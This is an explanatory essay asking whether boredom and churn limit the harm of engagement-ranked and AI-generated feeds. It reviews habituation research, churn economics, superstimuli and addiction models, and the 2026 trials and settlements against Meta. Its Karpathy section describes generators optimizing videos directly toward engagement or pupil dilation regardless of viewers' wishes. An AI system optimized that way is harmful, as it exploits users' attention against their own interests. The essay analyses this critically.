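# Does user habituation limit the damage of engagement-maximizing generative feeds?

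## What generative feeds are and what it means to tire of them

A feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos that a user sees on opening an app such as TikTok, Instagram or X. On most large platforms, software chooses and orders the items, mainly by predicting engagement, which is measurable behavior such as watching, clicking, liking, sharing and spending time. In a generative feed, AI models also make the items themselves, sometimes in response to a person's typed request. Critics have long worried that ranking by engagement keeps people on apps for longer than is good for them. Generative feeds add to this worry because they never have to run out of new material. A long-standing reply, which also applies to generative feeds, is that people get bored of most things and stop using them.

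### How a ranked feed works

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains plainly how feeds are built. A platform has too many posts to assess each one for every user, so a fast, rough step first cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate, based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. The software sorts the candidates by that estimate, with adjustments, and the top of the list becomes the feed.

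X (2026) has published code for its For You feed, so outsiders can follow the steps in more detail. Candidates come from two pools, recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by everybody else. For the larger pool, a retrieval model represents users and posts as lists of numbers and picks the posts that lie closest to the user. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and anything the user has already seen. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and outputs a probability for each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, lingering on the post and blocking its author. The score is a weighted sum:

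score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. As an invented example, suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −100. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.10. A post with a 6% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and no chance of a block scores 0.26 and ranks above the first, even though fewer people would like it.

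Platforms rank content by different user actions. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, YouTube ranks by expected watch time and Facebook by a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. The Institute says TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time, with finishing a video as a strong signal. The choice of actions affects what people make. When YouTube ranked by clicks, until 2012, clickbait thumbnails spread across the site.

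The platform logs whatever the user does next and uses the log as training data. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Companies used to retrain their models on such logs in batches. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that trains on feedback in real time, for uses such as ranking short videos. This creates a feedback loop. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with a user who watches several anime clips. The system infers a taste for anime, recommends more of it and collects more anime-related feedback, until travel and science have almost disappeared from the feed.

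This design accounts poorly for boredom. Companies want users to come back next month, but they have no good way to trace such a distant effect to one ranking decision, so they use momentary engagement as a proxy. The system may barely detect weariness that builds up over months until users change their behavior. X's ranking model also scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a post gets the same score even if four similar posts are about to appear above it. X partly corrects for this in a separate step that lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author.

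The predictions are also less accurate than these systems' reputation suggests, at least as measured by engagement. People already find the feeds hard to put down, yet when the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay appeared, users engaged with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

### Three kinds of generative feed

The most familiar kind is an ordinary feed with AI clips mixed in. *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test by the video-editing company Kapwing, in which 59% of the videos TikTok served to a fresh account were "AI slop", a common name for cheap, mass-produced AI content. That was about three times the rate on YouTube. A fresh account has no history, so the figure may not hold for a regular user. In a mixed feed, AI changes the supply of videos but not how they are ranked. *Measured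 from the feed* (2026) adds up the published counts of six AI video providers and gets about 6.2 billion videos a year, 3.8 billion of them from xAI's Grok Imagine. These counts don't show how many of the videos reach a feed or how many people watch them.

Other feeds carry only clips generated from people's prompts. OpenAI's Sora app and Meta's Vibes are the best-known examples. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) describes Sora as a social network with a vertical feed of ten-second AI clips, which users could like, comment on and remix. *Measured from the feed* crawled Sora's public feed over 54 days in early 2026 and collected 3.3 million videos, each listed with its prompt. In such feeds, a person still has the idea for every clip and the model generates it. The ranking system can only choose among the results, so the range of the feed depends on what people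 think to ask for.

Per-user generation removes that person. The system makes an item for one viewer, guided by that viewer's past responses, and may never show it to anyone else. *Generative Recommendation* (2023) proposed giving a recommender an AI editor to rework existing items for each user and an AI creator to make new ones. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) presented a working system for still images, REBECA, which uses a user's earlier ratings to generate pictures that suit them, without a prompt. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) distinguishes this from ordinary AI image-making because the user's preferences steer the generation and the aim is a better recommendation.

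Companies see commercial appeal in generative feeds. Jay Dang, who runs the startup Kaon AI, argues in PYMNTS's *AI Turns Entertainment Into a Product of One* that ranking can't find a user's ideal item if nobody has made it. On its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025, Meta told investors that people would soon open its apps to an AI that could "generate great personalized content for you". One quarter later, Meta (2026) again described creating content "specifically for people", this time to help them achieve their goals.

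*Google's Insane TV Patent Filing* (Barmack, 2026) describes a Google patent application for a television channel that would generate a continuous stream of programs from a viewer's history and personal data, adjust the programs to the viewer's behavior and insert advertising. The viewer's face and voice could appear in the shows. Google has announced no such product, and a patent examiner has issued a final rejection, finding that the claims merely combine earlier patents, though the company has until March 2027 to amend or appeal. Generating video for each user at scale is still mostly a plan, so arguments about its effects have to rely on evidence from other feeds.

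The technical term "generative recommender" can mislead, because such a system often creates no content. In the systems that Yang and colleagues study, every existing item has a short sequence of codes as its label. The model generates a sequence one code at a time, and the software maps it back to the item. Their main finding is that these recommenders narrow the range of items users see less than older recommenders do. The finding comes from a simulation in which AI agents chose among existing Amazon office products and toys, so it is not evidence about AI-made entertainment.

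The same caution applies to products, and none of the following is a generative feed in the sense used here. YouTube's "custom feed" takes a written prompt from the viewer and fills the feed with videos that creators have already uploaded. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, discusses generative models that write captions, labels and search queries inside a ranking system. X ranks posts with a model derived from its chatbot Grok.

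### What it means to tire of something

In everyday talk, "boredom" covers several processes that psychologists distinguish. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. A family that moves in beside a railway line notices every train in the first week but hardly any by the second month. Satiation is a drop in enjoyment as a person consumes more of something, and it reverses after a break. The fourth slice of pizza is less enjoyable than the first, but the first slice is good again the next day. Hedonic adaptation is slower and concerns general happiness. People feel happier after a pay rise, but their mood then drifts back towards its earlier level. Tolerance means that the same dose has less effect, so a person needs more to get the original effect. A coffee drinker who used to wake up on one cup, for example, now takes three.

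These processes can affect behavior differently, so evidence that people enjoy a feed less is not enough to show that they use it less. A satiated viewer closes the app tonight but may well open it tomorrow with their appetite restored. A viewer with something like tolerance could respond to weaker enjoyment by watching more. Hedonic adaptation might not visibly change behavior if the app has stopped making someone happier but has become part of their daily routine.

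Retention and churn are business measures of use. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. If 100 people join a gym on January 1 and 40 are still going 30 days later, its 30-day retention is 40%. Churn is the loss of users, as when a household cancels a streaming subscription. Both measures count people regardless of how they feel, so a gym member who dreads every visit still counts as retained.

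It also matters what a person has tired of. The narrowest case is a single item, such as a clip that was funny on Monday and dull on Tuesday. A viewer can also tire of a kind of content, so that the tenth video of a cat at a piano is boring even though it is new and no worse than the first nine. In the broadest case, the viewer has tired of flicking from clip to clip, whatever the clips contain.

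Ranked feeds already have defenses at the two narrower levels. X filters out posts the user has already seen, which deals with repeated items. To keep users from tiring of one kind of content, platforms spread the feed across posters and topics. They also try out new types of content on users to find fresh interests, and the Knight First Amendment Institute singles out TikTok for this practice. AI generation strengthens both defenses by adding to the supply of new items and, perhaps, of new kinds. But supplying more clips does not address weariness with scrolling itself. Someone who argues that users will get bored of generative feeds therefore has to specify the level, and the argument is strongest if people do tire of the activity.

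### Damage, and how boredom might limit it

Damage here means time the user would rather have spent otherwise, lower wellbeing, and lost sleep, work or time with other people. It excludes misinformation, fraud and the effects on human artists, which a feed can cause whether or not anyone tires of it. Long hours are not damage in themselves, so two hours that a user enjoys, can spare and would choose again do not count. Twenty minutes at one in the morning might, because they can cut into sleep.

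Engagement data cannot separate those cases. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) points out that engaging users does not prove that a feed serves their long-term preferences. It proposes a different warning sign, meaningful numbers of users who regret their time on a platform or report a loss of self-control. Surveys of regret address the disputed question directly, but they have their own bias, since some people may feel that they ought to regret screen time.

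For boredom to limit damage, a chain of events has to run its course:

1. The user's response to the feed weakens.
2. The user spends less time on it.
3. Users leave.
4. The company changes the feed to win them back or to keep the rest.

Any of these links can break. A viewer may enjoy the feed less but keep opening it out of habit. Another may cut down from three hours a day to two and stay there for years. Newcomers may replace the users who leave, so that the company sees no reason to act, or the company may act by making the feed more gripping but no better for anyone. Even if the chain breaks later, damage falls once people spend less time on the feed, provided that the hours they drop are the ones they regretted.

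Companies face mixed incentives at the fourth link. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent the attention they can sell to advertisers. Herlihy and colleagues argue that a company planning for the long term has reason to avoid choices that threaten the platform's survival. Companies have sometimes shown restraint. Facebook's 2018 formula gave extra weight to posts from friends and family, apparently giving up some short-term engagement for long-term satisfaction that the system could not measure. Instagram rolled back some changes to its feed after an outcry from users, though complaints are quicker and easier to notice than boredom.

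Three views of generative feeds differ on whether habituation limits the harm they do. On the limit view, habituation and churn (users leaving) cap the harm that any feed can do. On the superstimulus view, optimized content can avoid habituation or create a compulsion that survives it. This view is named after artificial stimuli that trigger a stronger response than the natural stimuli the response evolved for. On the self-control view, people keep using feeds they would rather use less, so their continued use is poor evidence that the feeds do them no harm.

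## The view that boredom and churn limit the damage

The limit view combines a psychological argument with a commercial one. People respond less to almost anything with repetition, so users should gradually find a feed less compelling. A company also loses money when users tire of its feed and leave, so it has a reason to stop pushing for more engagement before that happens, even if it doesn't care about their welfare.

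### How repetition weakens a response

A cat turns its head when a bell rings, but after enough rings it stops turning. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, use this example to show that habituation is not just fatigue. The first stages of the cat's hearing still respond to the bell as strongly as before, and if a mouse runs past, the cat may turn at the next ring. In 1966 Thompson and Spencer reviewed such experiments and listed nine regularities that hold across many species. Rankin and others revised the list in 2009, changing little and adding a tenth item. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, go through the revised list. Four of the properties matter most for feeds:

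- The response declines as the stimulus repeats, often steeply at first, until it levels off.
- The decline is faster when the repetitions come closer together.
- The response recovers at least partly after a break.
- The decline carries over to similar stimuli, though not completely.

Recovery is a problem for the view that boredom limits the damage, because a viewer who is bored at midnight may be interested again by breakfast. Two other features of habituation support the view. After several rounds of repetition and rest, the response falls faster each time, and part of the decline can last for days or weeks. If feeds work the same way, scrolling should get dull sooner each evening. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues attribute the lasting decline to the setting, because an animal that has often met a stimulus in one place comes to expect it there and so responds less to it.

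The effect of frequency is more complicated than the list suggests. Davis and Egger describe experiments in which responses declined faster when stimuli were closely spaced. But when researchers later tested all the animals at the same interval, the widely spaced stimuli had produced the larger decline. By analogy, a binge might cause quick boredom that soon wears off, while a little scrolling every day might reduce interest for longer, in which case boredom would protect binge viewers least.

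Much of this evidence concerns reflexes such as startle. Gershman (2024) argues in *Habituation as optimal filtering* that organisms habituate because they learn that a signal is harmless. The sensitive plant *Mimosa* folds its leaves when touched but reopens them during rain. A funny video is rewarding rather than merely harmless, so it could be an exception.

Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, argue that animals habituate to rewards too. In one of their experiments, rats could poke their snouts into a hole to switch on a light for five seconds, which rats find mildly rewarding. Some rats got the light at every poke, others only once every six minutes on average. The rats that got it every time poked less, and their poking declined faster within each half-hour session. Hungry animals, by contrast, usually work harder when food comes more often.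 Lloyd and colleagues conclude that sights and sounds lose their appeal much faster than food or water. They also cite a study in which people clicked on a square to earn food, pictures or remarks such as "good job", and the clicking slowed for all three rewards.

The rat experiment gives the limit view some support, since a feed offers sights and sounds. If viewers behave like the rats, they would tire of a feed sooner if they liked every clip than if they disliked many of them, so better predictions would bore them faster. But a rat in a box with a lamp is a very different setting from a person watching a feed, so this extrapolation is uncertain. According to the list of properties, very intense stimuli may produce no noticeable habituation, an exception that favors the superstimulus view.

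### How enjoyment fades

People can keep using something they no longer enjoy, so researchers also study enjoyment itself. In *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, Galak and Redden (2018) use "hedonic decline" for the drop in enjoyment that repeated exposure typically brings. They sort its causes into feedback from the body (such as a full stomach), changes in perception, and self-reflection. For example, a viewer might think "I've watched enough of these" even if every clip is new.

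In typical experiments, people replay the same game or rewatch the same video and enjoy it less, according to *Bored?*, an essay from ISSEP, a society for existential psychology. Feeds seldom repeat a clip, so this is better evidence about replaying a song than about using TikTok. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment falls steadily, falls rapidly or stays flat. If feed users differ in the same way, boredom drives away those who tire easily, and those who remain may well include the heaviest users.

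The "hedonic treadmill" extends the idea to happiness in general. As Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, explain, Brickman and Campbell proposed in 1971 that people judge each experience against a standard set by earlier ones. Good experiences raise the standard, so the same experience pleases less the next time. Frederick and Loewenstein later expressed this as a pair of equations:

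new standard = a × last experience + (1 − a) × old standard

pleasure = c + f(experience − standard)

Here a, a number between 0 and 1, is how fast the standard adjusts. The function f grows with the gap between the experience and the standard, and c is a constant for things that feel good whatever came before.

For example, suppose a viewer's standard is 4, every clip is worth 8 and a is 0.5. The gap is 4 for the first clip, then 2, 1 and 0.5. To keep the gap at 4, the clips would have to be worth 8, 10, 12, 14 and so on. Quality has to rise by a times the gap with each clip, so no fixed level of quality can keep a viewer equally pleased. But pleasure falls only as far as c, and if watching clips is pleasant in itself, c may be enough to keep someone watching.

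The evidence for the treadmill is weaker than its fame suggests. A 1978 study compared 22 lottery winners and 29 paralyzed accident victims with 22 other people. Luhmann and Intelisano point out that the accident victims were much less happy than the comparison group and that nobody had measured happiness before the events, yet many readers concluded from the study that people adapt to anything. Studies that follow people for years find that life satisfaction is stable for most, but that about 20% have large and lasting changes.

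### Why similarity matters most

Habituation to single clips does little to limit a feed that always has new ones. The view that boredom limits the damage depends much more on generalization, the carry-over of habituation from one stimulus to similar ones. If a feed converges on one formula, the viewer tires of all its items together. Suppose a system learns that a viewer watches videos of rescued dogs to the end, and serves 500 of them. By then the viewer has tired of such videos, and generating another 10,000 would not restore their interest.

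It is an open question how different the next clip has to be to escape habituation to earlier ones. Gershman's model assumes that habituation carries over less as stimuli become less alike. Studies of variety and interruption test this assumption on people. Content generated for each viewer is the hardest case, because a generator could in principle keep moving to new formulas.

Ranking by engagement may push feeds towards sameness. Samsun Knight, who teaches at the University of Toronto's business school, models this process mathematically in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. Knight assumes that people need some exposure to a style before they like it and get sick of it after too much. Engagement is therefore a misleading signal, because a song may score high only because its style is familiar, or low because listeners need more time with it.

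Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that when Knight simulated a system that mistakes familiarity for quality, it eventually stopped trying new things. In some cases it alternated between a good item that the user was sick of and a mediocre one, and never learned that a rest would make the good item enjoyable again. A somewhat less accurate system gave users more enjoyment in the long run, because its mistakes introduced unfamiliar styles and gave the favorites a rest. Knight sees a real-world parallel in superhero films. In 2025, for the first time since 2011, none took more than $700 million worldwide. The model assumes that people tire of a style, so it can't prove that they do, but it gives a reason to expect engagement-ranked feeds to bore users in this way.

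### The commercial argument

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the commercial case for this view to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026. A 20-year-old woman had sued Meta and YouTube, claiming that their apps had addicted her as a child. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), he said that people wrongly assume Meta gains by maximizing attention. If users were having a bad experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" He said that those who don't feel safe "eventually" leave and "join another community".

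Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, had testified a week earlier that profiting at the expense of people's wellbeing was "not good for the company, over the long run" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram chief grilled over his previous use of 'addiction' to describe smartphones*). Both executives were defending Meta in a lawsuit, so their testimony illustrates the argument but is weak evidence of how the company behaves.

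Simple arithmetic supports them. If a service loses the same share of its users every month, then:

lifetime profit from a user = monthly profit ÷ monthly churn

Suppose a user brings in $4 of profit a month and 2% of users leave each month. The average user is worth $200. A more gripping feed raises the monthly profit to $4.40 but wears people out, so churn rises to 2.5%. The average user is now worth $176 to the company, 12% less than before.

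For this to protect users, four premises have to hold:

1. People notice that the feed makes them worse off.
2. They can leave.
3. The company can measure the loss.
4. The company acts on it.

Zuckerberg assumed something like the first premise. Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) quotes his "basic assumption" that people use something more if it is valuable to them. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people also use something more if it is addictive, and Zuckerberg replied, "I don't think that applies here." But if value and addiction both increase use, we can't tell from heavy use alone which one is causing it.

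Adaptation can also stop people from noticing harm. *Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) reviews adaptation to noise, imprisonment, bereavement and disability as well as to pleasures. Someone who sleeps a little worse each month may come to consider tiredness normal. Research on self-control, including economic experiments, tests whether people recognize that they are worse off and whether they act on it.

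The second premise is doubtful if use builds a habit. Studies of whether heavy use weakens or strengthens the urge to return address this directly. According to a 2020 internal Meta document described by Michigan Public, 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. They may have valued it more or been less able to stop. People who leave one app may also move to another feed. A user who switches from Instagram to TikTok costs Meta money but may spend the evening in much the same way. The first AI video feeds offer a test of how readily people leave and where they go.

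The example above shows why measurement is difficult. After three months the more gripping feed has earned about 9% more per original user, and its total earnings stay ahead for almost four years. Companies can track long-term effects with a holdout, a group of users kept on the old version of a product for comparison, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that most platforms run no holdouts longer than a business quarter. Short tests can also make a good change look bad. Cutting annoying notifications may reduce use at first and improve retention months later, so a team that looks only at the first few weeks would drop the change. Companies have learned a lot from longer experiments with ads, notifications and feed ranking.

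Even a company that sees the loss may not act on it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says companies often tie employees' performance measures to engagement, so a manager can earn a bonus for a change that later hurts the company. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* describes internal Meta milestones for the average user's daily time on Instagram to rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for value and said Meta had shifted its focus from time goals to usefulness.

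Knight argues that platforms and users would both gain if companies planned further ahead and experimented more. This supports the idea that platforms and users share an interest, but it also implies that companies are not currently serving it. A company could also respond to churn by making its feed harder to leave instead of better, so the fourth premise needs evidence that optimizing for retention protects users.

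### Harm before boredom

Even if all four premises hold, someone who tires of a product may already have been harmed by it. A person who scrolls for two hours a night for six months and then deletes the app has spent about 360 hours on it. If they regret those hours, quitting won't recover them, nor will it change the result of an exam they failed because they slept too little. Mosseri conceded in court that some people spend more time on Instagram "than they feel good about, and that definitely happens". Boredom can limit how long each person's heavy use lasts, but the damage also depends on what happens before boredom sets in. Six months of heavy use might matter much more to a teenager in their last year of school than to an adult with free evenings.

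## The view that feeds can be made compelling enough to addict

People who hold the limit view assume that users will get bored and that bored users will leave. On the superstimulus view, either assumption can be wrong. The idea of a superstimulus comes from experiments on birds.

### Exaggerated eggs and beaks

Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch zoologist, studied what triggers instinctive behavior. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), he described an oystercatcher, a wading bird, that passed over its own egg and tried to sit on a giant one. Ringed plovers, whose eggs are light brown with darker spots, preferred white eggs with black spots. Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck also showed models to newly hatched herring gulls, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at an accurate model of a gull's head.

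The usual explanation is that an animal recognizes an egg or a beak by a few features, such as size, contrast or redness. No oystercatcher lays an egg too big to sit on, so a preference for bigger eggs did no harm in nature and could evolve without an upper limit. An experimenter can exaggerate the feature beyond anything the bird would normally encounter.

Deirdre Barrett, a Harvard psychologist, applied the idea to people in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010). Her examples include junk food, which exaggerates the sugar and fat that were scarce for our ancestors, and television, whose friendly faces substitute for company. Food offers the best test. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health had 20 adults live in a clinic and eat as much as they liked, with two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on minimally processed food. They ate about 500 more calories a day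 on the ultra-processed diet, although they did not rate its meals as noticeably more pleasant. So a product can raise consumption for at least two weeks without giving more pleasure.

But a strong first response may not last. Tinbergen's models show that an animal can respond more strongly to an artificial object than to the natural one when the two are compared directly, whereas a feed has to keep the same person's attention for months. The best support for a lasting effect is that very intense stimuli may not produce habituation.

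### Karpathy's argument

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for generated superstimuli in 2025, after Google released its video model Veo 3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes him at length. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. A platform such as TikTok can only show videos that people have already made, at some expense.
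2. Creators learn what people like, and ranking software learns which video to show to whom. Karpathy calls this combination "a very, very poor optimizer", even though it already works well enough to addict people.
3. A video model is a neural network, and its output is differentiable.
4. A company can therefore pick a measurable target, such as engagement, clicks on ads or the widening of the viewer's pupils, and adjust the videos directly to increase it.

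The third step needs some explanation. A neural network computes its output from a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. "Differentiable" means that software can calculate how a tiny change in any parameter would change the output. If there is also a differentiable formula that predicts watch time from a video, the software can work out which way to nudge every parameter at once:

new parameter = old parameter + step size × (change in predicted watch time per unit change in the parameter)

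Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeats small adjustments toward a goal many times. Suppose a viewer likes videos of people restoring rusty tools. A ranking system can find the best existing one. A generator could also vary the pace, the sound of the sandpaper and when the clean blade appears, and keep the changes that make the viewer watch longer. Karpathy thinks that just rewriting prompts repeatedly, without changing the model, may be powerful enough.

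Pupil dilation matters in this argument because people can't easily control it, whereas they choose what to like and, at least partly, how long to watch. Pupils widen with arousal whether or not people approve of what they are watching, so a system trained on pupil dilation would learn what grips viewers but not whether they want to watch it.

The argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. The video model is differentiable but the viewer is not, so the company needs a second model to predict the viewer's reaction, and that model's accuracy limits how compelling the videos can be. Experiments on per-user generation can test whether this works. Karpathy's argument also leaves out boredom, because it considers only the power of the optimizer. A system that optimized each clip separately could still bore its viewers within a month. Optimizing for return visits would discourage this,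 but the system would have much less feedback to learn from.

The Algorithmic Bridge goes further than Karpathy and predicts that AI video could raise teenagers' viewing from three hours a day to twelve, with content 10 or 100 times more addictive than TikTok. It offers no measurements to support these figures. Viewing time also cannot grow tenfold from three hours a day, because watching for all 24 hours would be only an eightfold increase.

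### Versions from online forums

Another argument, made on online forums, is that content gets worse the sooner its maker learns how the audience reacts, particularly when the maker tunes each item directly to the reaction. That feedback takes years to reach a film director, about a month to reach the producer of a television series, a few days to reach a YouTuber and hours to reach a ranking system. It would reach a generator that updated itself as people watched almost immediately. Stand-up comedy is a counterexample, since comedians hear within a second whether a joke has worked. Worse content is also not necessarily harder to put down. The person who makes this argument recoils from AI videos precisely when they start to be funny, and if many viewers felt that way, optimization would drive them off.

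*How reality turns to slop*, a forum essay, compares AI images to food engineered with salt, fat and sugar. AI images exaggerate cuteness, symmetry and sex appeal, which are easy to measure and therefore easy to train for. As people get used to these images, their baseline shifts, so the next images have to be more extreme. Here the hedonic treadmill leads to stronger content instead of to users leaving. The essay concedes that this escalation may have diminishing returns. A commenter objects that creators already oversupply every trend until people tire of it, which is roughly what the limit view predicts.

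### Do people learn to resist?

A common objection is that birds respond to superstimuli by reflex, whereas people learn. A viewer can notice that every clip follows the same formula, resent it and close the app. Barrett herself thinks that people, unlike Tinbergen's birds, can recognize an exaggerated stimulus and override the urge. Even gulls learn to some extent. Jack Hailman reported in *How an Instinct Is Learned* (1969) that newly hatched laughing gulls pecked readily at crude models, but after about a week in the nest they preferred models that looked like a real parent.

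The reply is that learning also creates superstimuli. In 1959 Harley Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a key lit in one shade of greenish yellow, which earned them food, and not at a slightly yellower key, which earned nothing. When he later tested them on a range of colors, they pecked most at a shade greener than the rewarded one, even though it had never earned them food. They had learned to favor greener shades as well as the rewarded color. A person who has learned to enjoy a certain kind of joke or plot twist could similarly respond most to an exaggerated version of it.

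Unlike a painted egg, a feed can also change in response to the viewer. If a viewer tires of one formula and starts skipping videos, the system records the skips and tries another. I think the objection therefore defeats the simplest version of the superstimulus view, in which one perfect video holds people forever, but it leaves open whether the system can find something new faster than viewers tire.

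### Two different claims about addiction

Warnings about addictive feeds often merge the claim that generated content can avoid habituation, so that people keep enjoying it, with the claim that people keep watching after the enjoyment has faded. If the first claim is right, heavy users should report that the feed is still fun. If the second is right, they should report less and less fun while opening the app as often as ever. Evidence that people get bored of AI videos would count against the first claim but not the second.

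A short story circulating on one forum illustrates the second. A man's viewing climbs from four hours a day to eight and a half, though he finds most of the clips just interesting enough. The system serves him these clips because users who were given a perfect feed logged out and never returned. Two established theories explain how something like this could happen in reality.

In *The neural basis of drug craving* (1993), Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish "wanting", the urge to obtain something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it, and argue that different brain processes produce them. Rats lick their lips in a characteristic way when they taste sugar, which gives researchers a measure of liking. When Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' reward circuits, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked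 their lips when they tasted sugar.

According to the theory of incentive sensitization, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more reactive to the drug and to anything that signals it, such as a syringe or a familiar street corner. This is the opposite of habituation. Liking may stay the same or fall, and the heightened wanting can last for years after a person quits. Spaced doses often sensitize animals more than continuous ones, so a break that restores a person's appetite may not weaken the urge. For a feed, the signals would be the app's icon and notifications. But drugs act on dopamine directly, while a video can affect it only through sight and hearing. Studies of heavy users can test whether feeds sensitize people in this way.

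### How tolerance can raise use

The second theory starts from tolerance, a form of habituation. Habituation can increase or reduce viewing, depending on why someone watches. Suppose someone watches clips to recover from a bad day and stops once they feel better, which at first takes 30 minutes. If each minute comes to give half as much relief, they need an hour. Another viewer just wants the most enjoyable way to spend the evening. When clips become half as enjoyable, this viewer prefers to read a book and watches less.

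Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, two economists, gave a general account in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, past use builds up a stock that fades over time:

stock tomorrow = (1 − d) × stock today + use today

Here d is the share of the stock that fades each day. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes the person worse off at any given level of use, which is tolerance. It also raises the benefit of using a little more, and this effect, called reinforcement, is what drives use up.

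An invented example shows how the two fit together. Suppose a person's wellbeing on a given day is (1 + 0.1 × stock) × hours − hours² ÷ 2 − 0.4 × stock, and a fifth of the stock fades each day. A new user has a stock of 0, and someone who has long watched two hours a day has a stock of 10.

| Hours watched today | Wellbeing of a new user | Wellbeing of a long-time user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
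| 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

The long-time user is worse off in every row, yet watches twice as much, because two hours is now the least bad option for today. Quitting would hurt at first but feel better than carrying on by the fifth day, so a person who considers only today keeps watching.

In Becker and Murphy's model, people consider how their choices will affect them later. Some become addicted anyway, because they care little about the future or because a crisis such as a divorce makes relief worth more to them now. They are choosing well by their own standards, so the model explains how use can rise as enjoyment falls without implying that anyone would rather have spent the time differently. For this rising use to be damaging, people must also misjudge their future or fail to follow their own plans.

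### Addictive design in court

In the United States, the second claim has become a legal argument. Plaintiffs say companies designed their apps to cause compulsive use and failed to warn about it. The cases concern feeds of mostly human-made posts, the kind Karpathy considers weakly optimized. A win for the plaintiffs therefore suggests at most that compulsion doesn't require AI generation.

The Los Angeles case in which Zuckerberg and Mosseri testified ended on March 25, 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jury blamed Meta and YouTube for the plaintiff's depression and anxiety. Half of the $6 million in damages was punitive. Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with her on every question and two sided with the companies. Meta responded that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Associated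 Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that it appealed in July. The verdict concerns one person's history and doesn't show how common such cases are. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the science of addiction behind the case.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). That verdict has little bearing on compulsion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* that a second addiction case against Meta never reached a jury, because the plaintiff dropped it after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled.

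On August 26, 2026, eight days into a federal trial, Meta settled with the states. Newsday puts the number at 48, all but Florida and New Mexico. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the payment as up to $17 billion over ten years and lists the main terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
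- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m.
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- the option of a feed without personalization

The settlement requires Meta to pay and add protections, but it does not establish that Instagram is addictive, because no jury ruled on the states' claims and Meta denied wrongdoing (The Star, *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children*, 2026). Companies also settle to avoid risk. The payment averages at most $1.7 billion a year, while *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports revenue of $64.6 billion for a single quarter. Meta (2026) said the protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too, which fits the concern that people who leave one feed move to another.

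The European Commission has made similar accusations. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (July 2026) extends the charge to Meta. Both findings are preliminary, so the companies can still challenge them before any fine, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July decision contestable.

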